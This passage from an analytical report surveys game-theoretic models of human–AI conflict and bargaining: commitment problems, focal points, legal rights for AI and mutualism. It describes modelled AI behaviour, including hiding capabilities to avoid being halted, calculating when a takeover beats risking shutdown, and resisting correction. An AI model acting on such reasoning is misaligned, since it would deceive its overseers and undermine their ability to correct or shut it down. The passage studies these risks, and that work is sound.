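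Goldstein thinks that humans and AI are unusually likely to disagree in this way. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AI, and such a war might depend on control of information and networks instead of territory. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, and their developers have little insight into how the systems will pursue their goals.

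These difficulties don't by themselves produce disagreement. Two people who have no idea how a coin will land can both put the chance of heads at one half. Goldstein therefore gives further reasons to expect the two sides' estimates to differ. AI may analyse evidence differently from people. People who regard AI as a mere tool may assume they would win and see no reason to bargain. Each side also has an incentive to bluff, because a party that looks stronger gets better terms.

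An AI may instead want to look weaker than it is. Mohseni's preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI that people are testing for dangerous capabilities and would halt if they knew it was highly capable. Suppose the AI values staying in operation at 100, and the test has a 30% chance of detecting that it is holding back. Holding back then gains it 70 on average, so it will hold back if it gives up less than 70 by doing so. As long as highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide their abilities in the model, including the well-meaning ones, which have their own reasons for wanting to continue. A person who catches an AI understating its abilities therefore learns something about its power, but not necessarily about its aims.

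### Promises that a growing power can't keep

Even if both sides know everything about each other's aims and power, peace is not guaranteed. Suppose the prize of 100 is available this year and again next year, and whoever wins a war keeps both. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 this year, but everybody knows that it will be 0.9 next year. If humans fight now, they can expect

$$0.7 \times 200 - 10 = 130$$

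If humans keep the peace, the most they can get this year is the whole prize, worth 100. Next year a war will be worth 80 to the AI, so it will leave them at most 20. Peace is therefore worth no more than 120 to humans, and they do better to attack.

The AI can expect only 50 from the war, and both sides would be better off if humans got 140 over the two years and the AI got 60. But even if the AI let humans have all of this year's prize, they would still need 40 of next year's to reach 140. By then the AI could get 80 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep a promise to accept 60. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to war but one can't trust the other to keep it. More information would not help the humans, since their distrust comes from an accurate understanding of what the AI will do.

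A smaller rise in power would leave room for agreement. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.7, humans could get up to 40 next year and 140 in all, more than they expect from a war. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon which suggests that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining through a gradual shift. He concludes that sudden jumps in AI capabilities would be among the most dangerous. He expects AI to gain power, perhaps abruptly, as developers use more data and computing power, and to gain it faster if AI systems improve themselves. One of his historical examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power.

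Some bargains would shift the balance of power. An AI that let people install an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who let the AI improve itself. Goldstein compares such bargains to disputes over high ground, such as the Golan Heights, which gives whoever holds it a military advantage. He proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. This would reassure people only if they could check that the limit was being kept, which is difficult if capable systems hide what they can do.

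The argument also treats humanity as a single decision-maker. A company that earns money from an AI, or a government that hopes to use it against a rival, may want the AI to become more powerful. Humans are therefore less likely to launch a preventive attack than the example implies, but the AI's promises are no more reliable.

### Limits that both sides can recognise

If a war does start, both sides may still want to keep it limited. Goldstein represents this choice with the following payoffs, with the AI's listed second:

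| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humans fight a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

A limited war is best for both sides, but a side gets nothing if it shows restraint and its opponent doesn't. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too.

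Thomas Schelling, whose account of coercion bears on the matplotlib dispute, also explained how opponents can coordinate without communicating, by using focal points, which are solutions that stand out to both sides. For example, people who win a prize if they all name the same positive number without conferring tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline can be a focal point because an army's enemy can recognise it as a stopping place. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is another example.

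Goldstein argues that many of these focal points would be missing between humans and AI. Each side in a human war can spare the other's civilians, hoping the other will do the same. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, and its data centres may stand in human cities, so people could hardly attack them without harming each other. He suggests creating counterparts, for example by publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers, or by giving AI its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

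An AI trained on human writing would probably recognise the usual limits on warfare as easily as people do. It would know that armies are not supposed to bomb hospitals. But it might have no reason to spare them if it had nothing similar for humans to spare in return. To identify something comparable, people would have to know what the AI would hate to lose, and therefore something about its aims.

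### When an AI gains from confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would do better to seize control than to let people keep the power to switch it off. In this model, the AI earns one unit of reward in each period that it runs. Its discount factor $\beta$ measures how far-sighted it is. At 0.99, it values each period's reward 1% less than that of the period before. If it cooperates, there is a chance $q$ in each period that people will shut it down for good. If it takes over, it pays a cost $C$, misses one period's reward, and is safe from then on. Taking over is better for it if

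$$C < \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} - \frac{1}{1-\beta(1-q)}$$

The first fraction is what the AI expects to earn after a takeover, and the second is what it expects to earn if it cooperates. Three of Saklakov's cases give these results:

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per period | Highest cost at which a takeover pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | None |

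A far-sighted AI would give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk of shutdown, while a very short-sighted one would not take over even if it lost no reward by doing so.

The formula doesn't specify what the AI is trying to achieve. The reward could come from curing diseases or from counting grains of sand. People could therefore predict a confrontation without knowing the AI's goal, as long as they knew how far-sighted it was and how much it would lose by a takeover. But that loss depends partly on its aims. Saklakov represents an aligned AI, one that cares about people, as an AI that would lose so much by harming them that a takeover is never worthwhile.

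In the model, vigilance can also backfire. If people raise the chance of shutdown from 1% to 5% per period, the far-sighted AI will accept a loss of up to 82 instead of 49, because it gives up less by ending cooperation.

These results depend heavily on Saklakov's assumption that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds half the time and that failure ends in permanent shutdown. The far-sighted AI can then expect 49.5 from trying and 50.25 from cooperating, so it should not try even if trying has no other downside. People may therefore be able to prevent conflict by making the success of a takeover uncertain, without changing what the AI wants.

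Saklakov then considers how humans would respond. If an AI would lose nothing by taking over, and each side knows the other's incentives, people will try to shut it down first, and no peaceful outcome is stable. Both sides are then in conflict in the narrow sense, and they fight because they understand each other. People who didn't know the AI's incentives might have left it running. Ignorance can be just as dangerous when the AI is harmless, because people who can't tell that it is harmless may attack it.

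### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to change these incentives by law. They argue that present law pushes both sides towards an attack. An AI is its developer's property, and a developer has good reason to replace or retrain one whose goals differ from its own. The AI in turn has reason to resist, and because governments would support the developer, its resistance may have to extend to people in general. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the situation with these payoffs, with the AI's again second:

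| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An attack here means any attempt to disable the other side permanently, including an ordinary shutdown. Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

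Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A peace treaty would not help either, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AI a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right would hurt humans about as much as it helped the AI, so the AI would have reason to expect them to withdraw it.

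They propose instead to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides benefit. In their example, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

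Trade of this kind requires little knowledge of the other side's aims. A laboratory that buys a vaccine from an AI in exchange for computing time has to know how much computing time the AI wants and whether the vaccine works, but not what the AI will do with the computing time. This is a great advantage if people can't discover an AI's aims. The problem that Katja Grace saw in trading with ants doesn't arise here, because both parties can understand an offer. But trading without knowing the AI's aims is also dangerous, because if the AI uses its earnings to become more powerful, each trade contributes to the kind of shift that makes its later promises unreliable.

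Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, the people could harm each other and had similar needs, which might not be true of humans and AI.

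The arithmetic also depends on treating a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less to a party than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking remains the better option. The scheme therefore needs patient parties or larger gains from trade. It also requires that neither party know which trade will be the last, since a party that knew would have no future trade to lose by attacking then.

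Even with trade, each side still needs to trust the other. Once peaceful trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, neither wants to attack a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, keeping the peace is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law can help even if nobody can enforce it against a powerful AI, because it gives both sides a focal point.

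They limit their argument to AI of moderate power, though they define this broadly and think trade could remain worthwhile long after AI surpasses people at most tasks. They concede that the most powerful systems may need nothing from humans and risk nothing by disempowering them.

### A peaceful bargain that leaves people worse off

Fearon's model compares a bargain with a war, while Mohseni compares it with the world before AI. Mohseni shows that a peaceful bargain both sides accept can still leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, or what it would get without a deal. For example, someone who hands over his wallet to avoid a beating is better off than if he had refused, but worse off than if he had never met the robber.

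The model makes no assumption about what goes on inside an AI. The preferences in it summarize what AI systems reliably do, much as aims do in this report. The two sides don't have to negotiate, as long as each can affect how well the other does and what they get depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. For example, the electricity system might learn that its computers break down when the maintenance workers' streets go dark, and leave those streets lit. The workers would keep coming to work, and the two sides would have something like a bargain without having communicated.

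Mohseni asks when such an arrangement can be a mutualism, which is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. The answer depends on a few quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Needed share | The share of all resources that makes humans as well off as before AI | 0.25 |
| Supporting share | The share that keeps up the human labour, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on | 0.1 |
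| Independence | The fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps if humans get less than the supporting share | Varies |
| AI's cost of conflict | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output | 0 at first |
| Alignment | The weight the AI gives to human welfare as opposed to its own goal | 0 |

In this example, AI makes resources four times as productive for humans. They had all the resources before, so they now need only a share of 0.25 to be just as well off.

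An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them a share only if this raises its own output. Suppose its independence is 0.6. Without human support, it produces 60% of what it could produce with all the resources and full support. If it leaves people 30% of the resources, it produces 70%, so both sides gain. Now suppose its independence is 0.8. It will give up at most 20% of the resources for human support, and people need 25%. In general, exchange can leave both sides better off only if

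$$\text{independence} < 1 - \max(\text{needed share},\ \text{supporting share})$$

Here the limit is 0.75. The condition doesn't include the AI's capability, so an AI can be far more capable than people and still have to treat them well if it depends on them enough.

Even below the limit, people may not get the share they need. Unless they could do better by refusing to cooperate, an AI with very strong bargaining power would leave them only the supporting share of 0.1, which would light the workers' streets but perhaps not the rest of the town. Mohseni's formula for human welfare gives them a payoff of about 0.33 in this case, compared with 0.63 before AI.

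At full independence, the AI gains nothing from human support, so people need another form of leverage. They must be able to damage the AI if bargaining fails, and in this example the damage must exceed a quarter of its full output. This would no longer be a mutualism, because the AI would be better off without people. It would tolerate them as a state tolerates a neighbour it could defeat only with heavy losses. This leverage also shrinks if the AI's output grows faster than the damage people can do. Without it, people would be in much the same position as Hume's rational but powerless creatures.

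People could then rely only on the AI's alignment, and Mohseni calculates how much of it they would need. With the values above, and at full independence, the weight on human welfare must be at least 0.28 if the AI can produce one unit of output with all the world's resources, 0.80 if it can produce ten, and 0.98 if it can produce a hundred. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two payoffs, but the required weight rises because the more an AI can do with a piece of land, the more it has to care about people to leave the land to them.

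Leverage also depends on who controls what the AI needs. If several groups can supply it, the AI can play them off against each other until each gets no more than its disagreement point. A group that alone controls the supply of advanced chips might keep benefiting from AI long after everyone else had lost their bargaining power. Whether others shared in the benefits would then depend on how that group treated them.

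### Being left alone

Matthew Barnett, whose 2024 essay Mohseni discusses, argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. In his view, satisfying people would take only a small share of a very rich economy, so an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what they have. Kiel Brennan-Marquez also questions the expectation of conflict and suggests mutualism, avoidance and indifference as alternatives.

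The case for expecting war has a gap, because two parties that want different things may avoid or ignore each other and never need to bargain. Avoidance requires little understanding. A cyclist can keep away from a magpie's tree without knowing why the bird attacks. Mohseni accepts that if an AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, people will be no worse off. But an AI could make people worse off without starting a war, for example by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. It could do this while indifferent to them, as Hawking's engineer was to the ants he flooded.

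Mohseni also replies that people may want more than a comfortable life. They may want to keep the ability to correct the AI, and even an AI with limited goals has a reason to resist correction. Let $c$ be the weight people give to control as opposed to consumption, $\rho$ the chance that they use full control to correct the AI, and $g$ the value it gets from its goal. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and no amount of wealth would make up for the loss of all control, people can be better off than before only if the AI's alignment is at least

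$$\frac{\rho g}{\rho g + c}$$

If $c$ is 0.5 and $g$ is 1, an AI that people would correct half the time needs an alignment of 0.5 to accept their oversight. If they would correct it 90% of the time, it needs 0.64. The AI has to care more about people as their oversight becomes more effective.

The disagreement with Barnett therefore depends largely on what AI systems will want. An AI that wants to prove one theorem may finish and have no further use for the world's electricity, but one that wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible can always use more. Mohseni assumes open-ended goals like the second when concluding that people would need an almost perfectly aligned AI, and acknowledges that this assumption could be false. Even if the engineers never find out what the computation in their region is for, they would know much better what to expect if they knew whether it would end.
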